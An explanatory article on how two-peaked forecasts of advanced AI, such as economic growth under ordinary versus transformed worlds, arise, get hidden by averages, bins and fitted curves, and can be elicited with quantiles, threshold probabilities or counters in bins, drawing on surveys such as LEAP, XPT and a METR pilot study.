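# Eliciting, scoring and combining forecasts of advanced AI when the outcomes cluster at extremes

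## What a two-peaked forecast is

A forecast of a quantity, such as an economy's growth rate, can be a single number or a probability distribution, which gives a chance to every range of possible values. Most distributions that forecasters draw up have one peak at the most likely value, with the chances falling away on either side. Forecasts of advanced AI are sometimes two-peaked, or bimodal, with a less likely region between the peaks. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, note that leaders of AI companies predict systems that will cure all diseases and supercharge economic growth, while sceptics expect a modest boost to productivity at most. Someone who takes both outcomes seriously and considers those in between less likely has a two-peaked forecast. A group's combined forecast can also have two peaks when its members split into camps.

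Two-peaked forecasts cause trouble because the most common way to summarise a forecast, or a panel of them, is to take an average. The average can fall in the gap between the peaks, and readers then believe that experts expect a middling future when none of them do.

Much of the evidence on what informed people expect of AI comes from two projects of the Forecasting Research Institute. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed several hundred computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists about AI roughly monthly since June 2025. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), specialists and generalists forecast threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). The generalists were superforecasters, people who had been among the most accurate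 in earlier, mostly geopolitical, tournaments. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. LEAP also includes 60 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

### A forecast with a hole in the middle

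Suppose a forecaster has to predict an economy's average annual growth over some future decade. She gives a 70% chance to a world where AI changes little and growth is an ordinary 2% or so a year, give or take one percentage point. She gives the other 30% to a world where AI has transformed the economy and growth is about 20% a year, give or take four points. Within each world, her uncertainty follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve. The "give or take" figure is the curve's standard deviation, which means growth has about a two-in-three chance of falling within that distance of the centre.

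Her forecast is a mixture. Drawing an outcome from a mixture means picking one of several distributions, with stated probabilities, and then drawing from that distribution. Here a weighted coin picks the world, and the growth rate is drawn from that world's bell curve, so every draw comes from one world or the other. A mixture is easily confused with a blend of the outcomes themselves. Adding 70% of a growth rate from the ordinary world to 30% of an independent one from the transformed world would produce a single narrow hump around 7.4%, where the forecaster expects no outcomes.

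The density at a value is the height of the forecast's curve there, and the area under the curve between two values is the probability that the outcome will fall between them. A mode is a local peak of the density. This forecast has modes at 2 and 20. The peak at 2 is about nine times as tall as the peak at 20, partly because the ordinary world is more likely and partly because its probability is spread over a narrower range of growth rates. On a chart, the peak at 20 would look like a low bump far to the right and be easy to dismiss, even though it accounts for 30% of the probability.

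The mean is the average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities, which here is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 20 = 7.4. That is near the lowest point between the two peaks, and the forecaster gives only about a 1 in 2,200 chance that growth will land within a point of it. The mean is still useful, for instance to someone whose gains are proportional to growth, but it is a very poor description of what she thinks will happen.

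The median is the value that the outcome is equally likely to be above or below, and here it is 2.6. She considers that growth rate plausible, but it does not reflect the possibility of the transformed world. The median can also fall in the gap between the two worlds. If she gave them equal chances, her median would be 5.6, a rate she would consider almost impossible.

The median is one case of a quantile, the value that a forecaster thinks the outcome will stay below with a stated probability. Fakoor, Kim and colleagues (2021) define quantiles formally in *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression*, using the cumulative curve F(z), the probability that the outcome is at most z. The quantile at level τ is the smallest z at which F(z) reaches τ. The quartiles of this forecast (its 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles) are 1.6, 2.6 and 16.1. The cumulative curve is almost flat between growth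 rates of 5 and 12, rising only from 0.699 to 0.707, so a small change in τ there produces a large change in the quantile. The 69% quantile is 4.2, which is rather good growth for an economy, while the 71% quantile is 12.7, which is faster than almost any on record.

A single normal curve with the same mean and variance as this forecast would misrepresent it across nearly the whole range of outcomes. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. For this mixture it is 73.5, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 8.6 points.) The forecaster gives less than 1% to growth between 5% and 12%, but the normal curve has 31% of its probability there. The curve also implies a 19% chance that the economy will shrink on average over the decade, compared with the forecaster's 1.6%.

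Imagining two possible worlds does not guarantee a forecast with two peaks. If she had expected 3.5% growth in the transformed world, with the same one-point spread as in the ordinary one, the two curves would have merged into a single peak. When two normal curves have equal standard deviations, their mixture can have two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. The heights of adult men and women differ on average, but by too little for their combined distribution to have two peaks.

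### One mind in two, or two camps

If ten people answer the growth question, the simplest way to combine their forecasts is to average the heights of their ten curves at every growth rate. The result is itself a mixture, equivalent to picking one of the ten people at random and then drawing from that person's distribution. Wallis (2005), in *Combining Density and Interval Forecasts*, proposed the mixture as the appropriate statistical model of a combined forecast. Other methods give different curves, but this one makes the next point easiest to see.

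Suppose all ten people on a unanimous panel hold the forecast just described, 70% ordinary and 30% transformed. Averaging their ten identical curves gives the same curve back, with peaks at 2 and 20. Now suppose that on a divided panel, seven people are sure of the ordinary world and three are sure of the transformed one. Each of the seven has a single bell curve centred on 2, and each of the three has a single bell curve centred on 20. Averaging these ten curves gives exactly the same result as the unanimous panel, even though nobody on the divided panel has a two-peaked forecast.

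A published curve with two peaks therefore doesn't show whether each forecaster is torn or whether the forecasters are certain and disagree with each other. Growth of 20% would astonish nobody in the unanimous panel, but seven of the ten people in the divided panel had all but ruled it out, because it lay 18 standard deviations from the centre of their forecasts. It would greatly damage the credibility of those seven and leave that of the other three intact. The unanimous panel has nothing to argue about, so only news from the outside world could narrow its forecast. Argument could in principle narrow the divided panel's forecast, although Karger and colleagues report that four months of discussion in the XPT moved neither side much.

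Murphy and colleagues quote one LEAP expert who was torn in this way, and who wrote of "the ambivalence I feel between competing narratives". One narrative was that AI is overhyped and good training data will run out, and the other was that humans are deluded in thinking only they have intelligence. The comment describes a mixture in words, but it doesn't show whether the expert's numbers had two peaks.

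A survey that collects only each person's median would give a misleading impression of both panels. All ten members of the unanimous panel would answer 2.6, which would look like firm agreement on ordinary growth and hide the 30% chance of transformation. The divided panel would give seven answers of 2 and three of 20, which would show the split but not how sure each side was. To tell the panels apart and capture everything their members believe, the survey would need each person's whole distribution, or at least enough of it to show a second peak.

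### Splitting the variance

Statisticians have an exact way to divide a panel's total spread into a part that lies inside people's heads and a part that lies between them. Within-forecaster uncertainty is the spread inside one person's own forecast. Between-forecaster disagreement is the spread between different people's central forecasts, here their means. The law of total variance states that the two add up to the variance of the combined curve:

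total variance = average of the forecasters' own variances + variance of the forecasters' means

Knüppel and Krüger (2021), in *Forecast Uncertainty, Disagreement, and the Linear Pool*, write it for forecasters who may carry unequal weights. If forecaster i has weight wᵢ, mean mᵢ and variance vᵢ, and m is the weighted average of the means, then

v = Σ wᵢvᵢ + Σ wᵢ(mᵢ − m)²

This follows from splitting an outcome's distance from the overall mean into two parts, which are its distance from the mean of the forecaster who produced it and the distance of that forecaster's mean from the overall mean. Squaring their sum gives two squares and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero because the distances above and below each forecaster's own mean cancel out.

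In the divided panel, the two camps have weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The within-forecaster part is 0.7 × 1² + 0.3 × 4² = 5.5. The between-forecaster part is 0.7 × (2 − 7.4)² + 0.3 × (20 − 7.4)² = 20.4 + 47.6 = 68.0. The total is 73.5, and disagreement accounts for 93% of it.

In the unanimous panel every forecaster's mean is 7.4, so the disagreement term is zero and all 73.5 of the variance is within-forecaster. Applying the same law to a single forecaster, with worlds in place of people, splits that variance into 5.5 for uncertainty about growth within each world and 68.0 for uncertainty about which world will come. Every member therefore shares the uncertainty that appeared as disagreement between camps in the divided panel.

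Panels can also fall in between. If five people give the transformed world a 10% chance and five give it 50%, the average is still 30%, so the combined curve is the same. But the two groups' mean forecasts are 3.8 and 11, and disagreement accounts for 18% of the variance.

| Panel of ten | Medians that members would report | Within-forecaster variance | Between-forecaster variance |
|---|---|---|---|
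| All give the transformed world 30% | 2.6 | 73.5 (100%) | 0 (0%) |
| Five give it 10%, five give it 50% | 2.1 and 5.6 | 60.6 (82%) | 13.0 (18%) |
| Seven are sure of ordinary growth, three of transformed | 2 and 20 | 5.5 (7%) | 68.0 (93%) |

Murphy and colleagues make the same calculation for LEAP and find that each part is roughly half of the total across the questions that allow it. This split measures how much of the spread comes from each source, but finding out whether a forecast has two peaks requires looking at its shape. The single normal curve with mean 7.4 and variance 73.5 has the same variance as the mixture but only one peak. A panel whose means ran evenly from low to high, with no camps, could also have 93% of its variance between forecasters.

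### Yes-or-no events have no peaks

Growth is a quantity, so a forecast of it can be a curve that rises and falls over a range of possible values. Many of the best-known forecasts about AI instead concern events, especially whether AI will cause a catastrophe. People in the field call the probability of this "P(doom)". Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that with so little evidence, policymakers and risk analysts need not ask only for a probability. When they do ask for one, they get only a single number.

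A single probability p fully describes a forecast of a yes-or-no event, since the probability of no is 1 − p. The term "bimodal" is not useful for such a forecast, because there are no values between yes and no where the probability could dip. If two bars counted as two peaks, every forecast short of certainty would be bimodal. A probability of 50% means an even chance of yes or no, not an outcome halfway between them.

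For such events, "bimodal" can describe only how the probabilities of a panel's members are spread. The growth question becomes such an event if we ask whether growth will average more than 10% a year. On the unanimous panel, everyone says 30%, so a chart of their answers has a single peak. On the divided panel, seven people say practically zero and three say 99%, so the chart has a peak at each end, though the average is again 30%. Those two peaks show how opinion is distributed across the panel, whereas the peaks at 2 and 20 in the growth forecast show where the forecaster thinks the outcome may fall.

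A single forecaster may still be torn between two probabilities for an event. She may think, "If the optimists are right, the chance is tiny, and if they are wrong, it is high." Her overall probability is the average of the two, weighted by how much she trusts each side. Suppose she is about to toss a coin. If she knows that it is fair, her probability of heads is one half. It is also one half if she knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails and has no idea which. The two cases differ only after the first toss, when her probability of heads stays at one half for the fair coin but moves to zero or one for the trick coin. To find out which kind of 50% a forecaster has in mind, one has to ask what she would say if she learned which coin it was.

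## Checking whether AI forecasts really have two peaks

The forecaster in the growth example expects either an ordinary economy or a transformed one. Her view makes sense only if something would push growth away from the rates in between. People who think this way about AI usually have in mind either AI research that speeds itself up or alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend), which they expect either to work or to fail.

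### Why the middle might be unlikely

If AI systems did nearly all the work of improving AI, each improvement would bring the next one sooner. While people still have to do some slow and essential part of that work, the feedback stays weak and AI remains a useful tool. Once AI can do that part too, progress could compound. A small difference in ability near the threshold would then produce a large difference in outcome, and few paths would end in the middle. *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 expert workshop held by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, notes that some observers see the use of AI in AI research as a step towards full automation and rapid acceleration, while others see only a mundane extension of existing software tools.

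AI researchers have long been undecided about this mechanism. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 of them from late 2023. Some were asked about the argument that such a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave the argument a 41–60% chance of being broadly correct, as in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

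The argument for two peaks based on alignment is shorter. Lovre's *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution of future value* sets out a simplified version to reject it. In this version, someone soon builds an enormously powerful AI. If people have already solved alignment and applied the solution, something close to utopia follows; otherwise, everyone dies. Nearly all the probability therefore lies near 0% or 100% of the value of the best possible future.

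### A pilot study of acceleration

In 2025 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot study of self-accelerating AI research. They asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in speed. They measured progress by effective compute, which combines the computing power that goes into a model with improvements in algorithms. If a model has twice the computing power and its algorithms need half as much of it for the same performance, its effective compute is four times as large. Progress would count as three times faster if effective compute grew by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

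The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When they supposed that AI systems had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians moved to 20.5% and 18%, which removed most of the disagreement. Supposing that AI had beaten people on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, made little difference, because many participants already expected that by 2027.

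The groups disagreed far more about what would follow. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of global energy use within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID. For every event, the superforecasters' median was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups raised their figures when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, had arrived. Superforecasters were split on that, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to hold the effects back.

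METR calls the results only suggestive, since the sample was tiny and participants differed by several orders of magnitude on several questions. The questions were also about yes-or-no events, so the answers can't show whether anyone's forecast had a gap in the middle. A 20% chance that progress at least triples could fit either a smooth curve that tails off past threefold or a curve with one peak at the ordinary pace and another at ten times that pace. The results do suggest that a panel might split on the chance of upheaval, where people can differ more than thirtyfold even when they roughly agree on the chance of acceleration.

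### Arguments for a single peak

Lovre expects the future to remain a compromise between many parties, much as the present is. Weaker AI systems would change the world, and probably make it more resilient, before any AI could permanently disempower humanity. AI abilities are also uneven, so an AI that is superhuman at mathematics need not be superhuman at anything else. Alignment may be fairly easy, but humanity probably won't use it to pursue the most ambitious moral goals, so the future would fall well short of 100%. Trade with AIs may also be easier than the standard story assumes, so even AIs with their own goals could leave room for human ones. Lovre gives these reasons as a quick list with a sketched curve and no numbers. They explain how intermediate outcomes could come about, but not how likely those outcomes are. Much depends on how quickly AI advances, because a sudden rise may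 not give people the time to bargain and correct mistakes that a gradual one would.

The philosopher Toby Ord raises a different objection, about dates, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). He argues that a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive should have one broad peak with a long right tail, because well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range. Many of those people give broad forecasts themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is known for expecting powerful AI soon. He considers 2028 the single most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, yet he gives only a 27% chance that it will arrive by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord's own forecast, for AI powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned,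 has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

Ord's case for a single peak is persuasive for forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, but the same beliefs can produce two peaks in a forecast of what the world will look like in a given year. By Ord's reading, Kokotajlo's curve gives a 28% chance that such AI will arrive during the current US presidential term. If its arrival would transform the economy quickly, a forecast of the economy at the end of the term should give about 28% to a transformed economy and 72% to one not yet transformed.

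Froolow's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* questions how useful an average is, rather than how many peaks the forecasts have. Many models treat an AI catastrophe as a chain of steps that must all happen. For instance, alignment must prove hard, and a misaligned system must then gain enough power to disempower humanity. Froolow asked 42 people for the probability of each step, then simulated 5,000 possible worlds. Each simulation drew one person's answer at random for each step and multiplied those answers together.

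Low draws matter more than high ones in such a chain. Six steps at 60% each give a risk of about 5%. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and adding a sixth step can't raise that figure, even at 100%. Slightly more than half of Froolow's simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, while about 5% had a risk of 50% or more. Multiplying the survey's estimates while ignoring the uncertainty about them gave 18.7%, but few of the simulated worlds had a risk close to that. Froolow's headline figure is 1.6%, a geometric average of the odds, which gives low-risk worlds more influence. Froolow warns against making too much of that figure and prefers to show the whole distribution.

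The result is a pile at one extreme with a long tail. It shows how risk differs across Froolow's worlds, not what might happen in any one of them. As with the trick coin, someone betting before they learn which world is real should use the ordinary average of the risks, not 1.6%. The method also draws the estimate for each step from a different person. If people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about the others, it will produce too few very high-risk worlds.

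### What the surveys have found

LEAP has asked its panellists directly how large AI's impact will be by 2040. They divide 100% probability among levels 5 to 10 of the technological Richter scale, on which the writer Nate Silver ranks inventions by their effect on society, in roughly logarithmic steps. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is an event on a par with the rise of humans.

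The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the April and May 2026 wave, experts on average gave 35% to level 8 ("technology of the century"), 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. The other 30% was spread over levels 5 to 7. Superforecasters' averages for the top three levels were almost the same, at 34%, 23% and 8.5%. Both groups' averages have one peak, at level 8, with substantial probability on either side. Among experts who also answered in 2025, the share who considered level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

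This is evidence against the idea that the panel as a whole expects either very little or nearly everything. It says much less about individuals, because an average can have one peak when nobody's forecast does. Imagine three experts who divide their probability like this:

| | Level 6 | Level 7 | Level 8 | Level 9 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Expert B | 0% | 45% | 10% | 45% | 0% |
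| Expert C | 0% | 0% | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Average | 13% | 18% | 37% | 18% | 13% |

Each of these forecasters thinks two levels are likely and the one in between is unlikely. Because their gaps fall in different places, the average of their forecasts shows no gap. Knowing only each person's most likely level wouldn't reveal the second peaks either.

Some people have two-peaked views about AI. Several of Froolow's respondents said they couldn't answer accurately because their probabilities for a step had two peaks and the form accepted only one number. It is unclear how common these views are.

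Two older surveys asked how good or bad the long-run effects of advanced AI would be. They are now history, since they came before today's AI systems, but the question could hardly suit a search for two peaks better. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled four groups in 2012 and 2013. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and then divide 100% among five outcomes. The averages were:

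| Group | Extremely good | Good on balance | Neutral | Bad on balance | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants at conferences on AGI | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| Participants at a conference on the philosophy of AI | 17% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 31% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| Most-cited AI authors | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% |

Only the answers from the AGI conferences formed a clear U shape. The most-cited authors' answers had a single peak at "good on balance". The shape therefore depends heavily on who is asked, although only 29 of the most-cited authors replied. The averages don't show whether the AGI group was a mix of optimists and pessimists or whether individuals put substantial probability on both extremes.

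Grace and colleagues came closer to answering that in 2023, with a similar question and about 2,700 responses. They found that 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, 48% still gave at least 5% to extremely bad ones, such as human extinction. But a forecast can include both extremes without having two peaks. If someone gave 5% to each extreme and 30% to each of the three outcomes in between, their forecast would have one broad peak in the middle.

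LEAP's 2026 wave included a newer question on whether AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive or negative. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters predicted a somewhat or very positive effect. These percentages count people by the answer they chose, so they can't show how any one person would have spread probability over the outcomes.

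### How a chart can create or hide a peak

Answer bins can change the apparent shape of a forecast. If a survey offered the growth forecaster the bins "below 2%", "2% to 20%" and "above 20%", she would give them 35%, 50% and 15%. The chart would have a single peak in the middle, over the range that she considers nearly impossible. Bins can also make a forecast with one peak appear to have two. Cutting the single bell curve with mean 7.4 and standard deviation 8.6 at 3%, 6%, 9% and 12% gives five bins that hold about 30%, 13%, 14%, 13% and 30%. The outer bins hold more only because they are open-ended and cover a much wider range than the bins between them, but the chart looks like a split between pessimists and optimists.

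Müller and Bostrom report a real poll that used such bins. It was taken at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College and asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. The choices were within 10 years, 11 to 25 years, 26 to 50 years, more than 50 years, and never. The last two each got 41% of the votes. "More than 50 years" has no upper limit, so nobody can work out how densely those votes cluster, and "never" isn't a date. The labels in the five-outcome question have no measured widths either. "Extremely bad" might cover a much wider range of futures than "neutral".

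Round numbers also produce false peaks. Some people write 50% when they mean they have no idea, and 0% or 100% when they mean "almost certainly not" or "almost certainly". In part of their survey, Grace and colleagues asked how much less AI progress there would have been with half as much of inputs such as funding or training data. So many people answered 0% or 100% that the researchers suspected a misunderstanding. Froolow's respondents entered the same probability as "50%", "50" and "0.5", and anyone who reads 0.5 as half a percent turns a 50% forecast into one near zero.

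People can also give different answers because they have different events in mind. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, though the two events are nearly the same. If half a panel read "AGI" one way and half another, their dates could form two clusters even if they didn't disagree about the future. The Forecasting Research Institute's post on the 2026 wave describes AGI in two ways. The main text requires AI to outdo a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the relevant tasks in every largely non-physical occupation, while a footnote refers to top human performance.

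Fitting a curve to someone's answers can erase a second peak. Grace and colleagues asked each person for three points on a timeline and fitted a gamma curve through them. A gamma curve never has two peaks, so the fitted curve couldn't show two even if the person's beliefs had them. Murphy and colleagues fitted either a gamma or a beta curve to LEAP's answers. A beta curve can rise towards both ends of its range, but it can't have two peaks between those ends.

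The choice of scale is a subtler problem, especially for a panel's probabilities of an event. Probabilities near 0 and 1 look crowded together on an ordinary axis, although the difference between 1% and 0.01% can matter a great deal, so analysts often convert probabilities to log-odds, x = ln(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes about 2.2 and 99% becomes about 4.6, and the scale has no limit in either direction.

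Suppose that a panel's log-odds form one bell curve, centred on 0 (a probability of 50%) with variance σ². To draw the same panel on an ordinary probability axis, one has to multiply the height of the curve by 1 / (p(1 − p)), because a step of one percentage point covers more log-odds near the ends than in the middle. The density becomes

f(p) ∝ exp(−x² / 2σ²) × 1 / (p(1 − p))

The exponential part falls as p moves away from 50%, and the other part rises. Close to the centre, the logarithm of 1 / (p(1 − p)) is approximately ln 4 + x²/4, so

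ln f(p) ≈ constant + x² × (1/4 − 1/(2σ²))

When σ² is below 2, the bracket is negative and the density peaks at 50%. When σ² exceeds 2, the bracket is positive and the density has a low point at 50%, so the chart is U-shaped.

Two peaks can appear even when the panel isn't extreme. When the log-odds have a variance of 2, about a third of the members give probabilities below 20% or above 80%. With a standard deviation of 1, only 3% of the panel gives probabilities below 10% or above 90%, and 31% gives probabilities between 40% and 60%. With a standard deviation of 3, those shares become 46% and 11%. A chart of the wider panel's probabilities would appear to show two camps, but its log-odds have a single peak and no natural dividing line. If the centre isn't at 50%, the log-odds need a larger variance before a second peak appears in the probabilities.

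### A procedure for checking

The first step is to plot every individual answer, or each person's curve if people gave whole distributions, before averaging anything. Grace and colleagues did something similar for their five-outcome question, with a chart that gives each of 800 randomly chosen respondents a narrow bar. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends shading the range that holds the middle half of respondents' curves. This shows how widely people differ, but the shaded band looks the same whether they are spread evenly across it or bunched at its edges. AI Impacts also merges the task and occupation wordings, but a check for two peaks should keep them separate.

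The next check is to redraw the chart on another sensible scale and with different bins. The growth forecast passes this test. Ten years of growth at 2% would make an economy about 1.2 times its original size, and ten years at 20% about six times. Charts of the final size and of its logarithm both still have two peaks with a gap between them. A U shape that disappears when probabilities are converted to log-odds is much weaker evidence of separate camps. It is best to choose the scales before seeing the answers, because any smooth distribution is flat on some scale.

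The dip test can then help to judge whether a gap in a panel's answers might be chance. It measures the largest vertical distance between the cumulative curve of the answers and the closest cumulative curve of a distribution with one peak. If that distance is larger than samples from a flat distribution would usually produce, a single peak is a poor explanation. With a panel of 18, like METR's, the test can detect only a stark split. Round numbers can produce a false positive because they turn a smooth cumulative curve into a staircase, so it is worth repeating the test after adding a little random noise to each answer.

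The alternative is to compare the fit of one bell curve with that of a mixture of two. The mixture always fits at least as well, because it has five adjustable numbers where the single curve has two, so the comparison has to penalise the extra numbers. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion, k ln n − 2 ln L, where k is the number of adjustable numbers, n the number of answers and L the likelihood of the answers under the fitted curve; lower is better. If 50 panellists' central growth forecasts were scattered like the curve with peaks at 2 and 20, the mixture would typically score about 100 points lower than the single curve, and a difference of 10 already counts as very strong evidence. A mixture can also score better when the answers are merely skewed, as forecasts of arrival dates tend to be, so the fitted curve must also dip between its two parts to show two peaks.

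Neither test is needed for one person's complete forecast. It isn't a sample of anything, so one can simply look for a dip.

The last check is to read the reasons people gave for their answers. Murphy and colleagues discarded a question about AI in school classrooms because forecasters had interpreted it in opposite ways. They kept one on whether AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040. A quarter of experts gave this less than about 30%, and another quarter gave it more than about 81%. The written reasons show that people with high forecasts tended to count any meaningful help from AI, while those with low forecasts often required a contribution that people probably couldn't have made without AI. At least part of the gap came from disagreement about what "substantially assist" means.

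## Choosing an answer format that can show two peaks

Readers can check a forecast for two peaks only if the answer format let the forecaster express them. The formats below range from a single box to a set of curves that the forecaster adds together.

### One number

A box for a single figure takes seconds to fill in, but it doesn't specify which figure the forecaster should give. The growth forecaster could give her mean of 7.4, her median of 2.6 or her most likely value of 2.

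Even specialists sometimes treat the median and the most likely value as interchangeable. Dstl's *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* (2014), a guide from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, advises interviewers who want a median to ask for the most likely value, to avoid confusing people. That does little harm when a forecast is symmetrical with one peak. But if the growth forecaster reversed her odds and gave the transformed world 70%, her median would be 17.7, while her most likely value would still be 2, because the ordinary world's peak is so narrow and tall.

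A second box for the spread would not help much. In the experiments that Dstl reviews, people judged the medians of samples well but usually overestimated the variance of samples with two peaks.

If there is room for only one number, it is better to ask for the probability of crossing a threshold in the suspected gap between the peaks. The question "What is the chance that growth will average more than 8%?" would get the answer 30%, which is far more informative than 2.6.

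### Three quantiles

LEAP panellists give quartiles for most quantities, either typing them in or dragging them into place on a chart. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes a careful way to get quartiles, part of the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF). The expert first writes down a range outside which the outcome would be very surprising. She then picks her median and splits the outcomes on each side of it into two equally likely parts. Starting with the range makes her think about extreme outcomes before she has settled on a central figure.

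SHELF uses quartiles partly because people are bad at judging extreme quantiles. O'Hagan asked people on a training course to imagine driving a taxi to Heathrow. He first asked some for a journey time they were 95% sure not to exceed, and others for one they were "almost sure" not to exceed. Both groups' answers averaged about 90 minutes, as if the two phrases meant the same thing.

Quartiles take more effort to give than a single number. When Dstl tried the method on four analysts, the analysts struggled at first to understand what the lower and upper quartiles were. Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP's experts spend a median of 44 minutes on a survey of five or six questions, although that includes writing out their reasons.

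Three quantiles can't show the gap in the growth forecast. Her 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles are 0.9, 2.6 and 21.7. The following curve, in which z is a draw from a standard normal distribution, has the same three quantiles:

growth = 0.78 + 1.79 × e^(1.92z)

This is a lognormal curve shifted to the right, with one peak just above 0.8 and a long tail. It assigns a 16% probability to growth between 5% and 12%, where the forecaster assigns less than 1%. Someone who saw only the three numbers could not tell which of the two forecasts they described.

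Other sets of three quantiles have the same weakness. Dividing the probability between two neighbouring quantiles by the distance between them gives the curve's average height over that stretch. If a curve has one peak, these averages can rise and then fall, but they can't fall and then rise. Showing a dip therefore takes at least three average heights, and three quantiles give only two. They can show a dip if the quantity has a known limit at one or both ends, because each limit marks off another stretch. For example, if a quantity can't fall below 0 and someone's quartiles are 10, 50 and 55, the average heights are 2.5%, 0.6% and 5% per point, so the curve must dip in the middle.

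Five quantiles are enough to show the gap in the growth forecast:

| Stretch of growth rates | Probability | Average height (probability per point) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.6 | 15% | 21% |
| 1.6 to 2.6 | 25% | 25% |
| 2.6 to 16.1 | 25% | 1.9% |
| 16.1 to 21.7 | 15% | 2.7% |

The last height is slightly greater than the one before it, so the curve must have a second peak. But if she had given 25 as her 90% quantile instead of 21.7, the last height would have been 1.7% and there would have been no evidence of a second peak.

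SHELF also has a version that uses tertiles, which divide the outcomes into three equally likely parts. It does worse than quartiles here. The forecaster's tertiles are 1.9 and 3.7, and her median is 2.6. All three numbers describe an ordinary economy, because the transformed world lies entirely within the top third. A lognormal curve fitted to them puts the chance of growth above 12% at only about 2%, while she puts it at 29%. Her initial range would have given some sign of the transformed world, but SHELF doesn't normally use the range when fitting the curve.

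### Probabilities at fixed values

The survey's designers can instead choose the values and ask the forecaster for the probabilities. If they asked for the chance that growth will be below 0%, 5%, 12% and 20%, she would answer 2%, 70%, 71% and 85%. The rise of only one percentage point between 5% and 12% growth shows the gap between her two peaks. This format requires four answers, each the probability of a yes-or-no event.

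The thresholds have to be in the right places to reveal two peaks. Dstl describes a version that calculates them from the forecaster's own range and median. If her range ran from −1% to 30%, with a median of 2.6%, the formula would put the thresholds at 1.4% and 11.7%. She would give a 19% chance of growth below 1.4% and a 29% chance of growth above 11.7%. A curve with one peak could also match those answers, because the interval from 2.6% to 11.7% includes both the upper end of ordinary growth and the gap between the peaks. Designers therefore need some idea of where the gap might be, perhaps from a few interviews or from the written reasons in an earlier survey.

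The thresholds also influence the answers. O'Hagan asked roughly 180 people on his courses how likely it was that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and how likely that it had counted more than 2 million. Those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities on both questions. Someone first asked whether growth will exceed 20% may likewise give high growth a higher probability. Varying the order of the thresholds between respondents will show how large the effect is, though it won't remove it.

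### Counters in bins

In the roulette method, the forecaster places counters in a row of bins to build a rough picture of her distribution. *Proposal for a Five-Step Method to Elicit Expert Judgment*, which traces the method to 1987, describes a version with 20 counters worth 5% each. Dstl suggests asking for a range first and cutting it into ten equal bins. With a range of −5% to 35%, the growth forecaster's counters would fall like this:

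| Growth (%) | −5 to −1 | −1 to 3 | 3 to 7 | 7 to 11 | 11 to 15 | 15 to 19 | 19 to 23 | 23 to 27 | 27 to 31 | 31 to 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counters | 0 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The gap is easy to see, and she only had to decide where to put 20 objects. Fewer bins would also show the gap if their edges were well placed. With edges at 0, 5, 12 and 20, the five bins would hold 2%, 68%, 1%, 14% and 15%.

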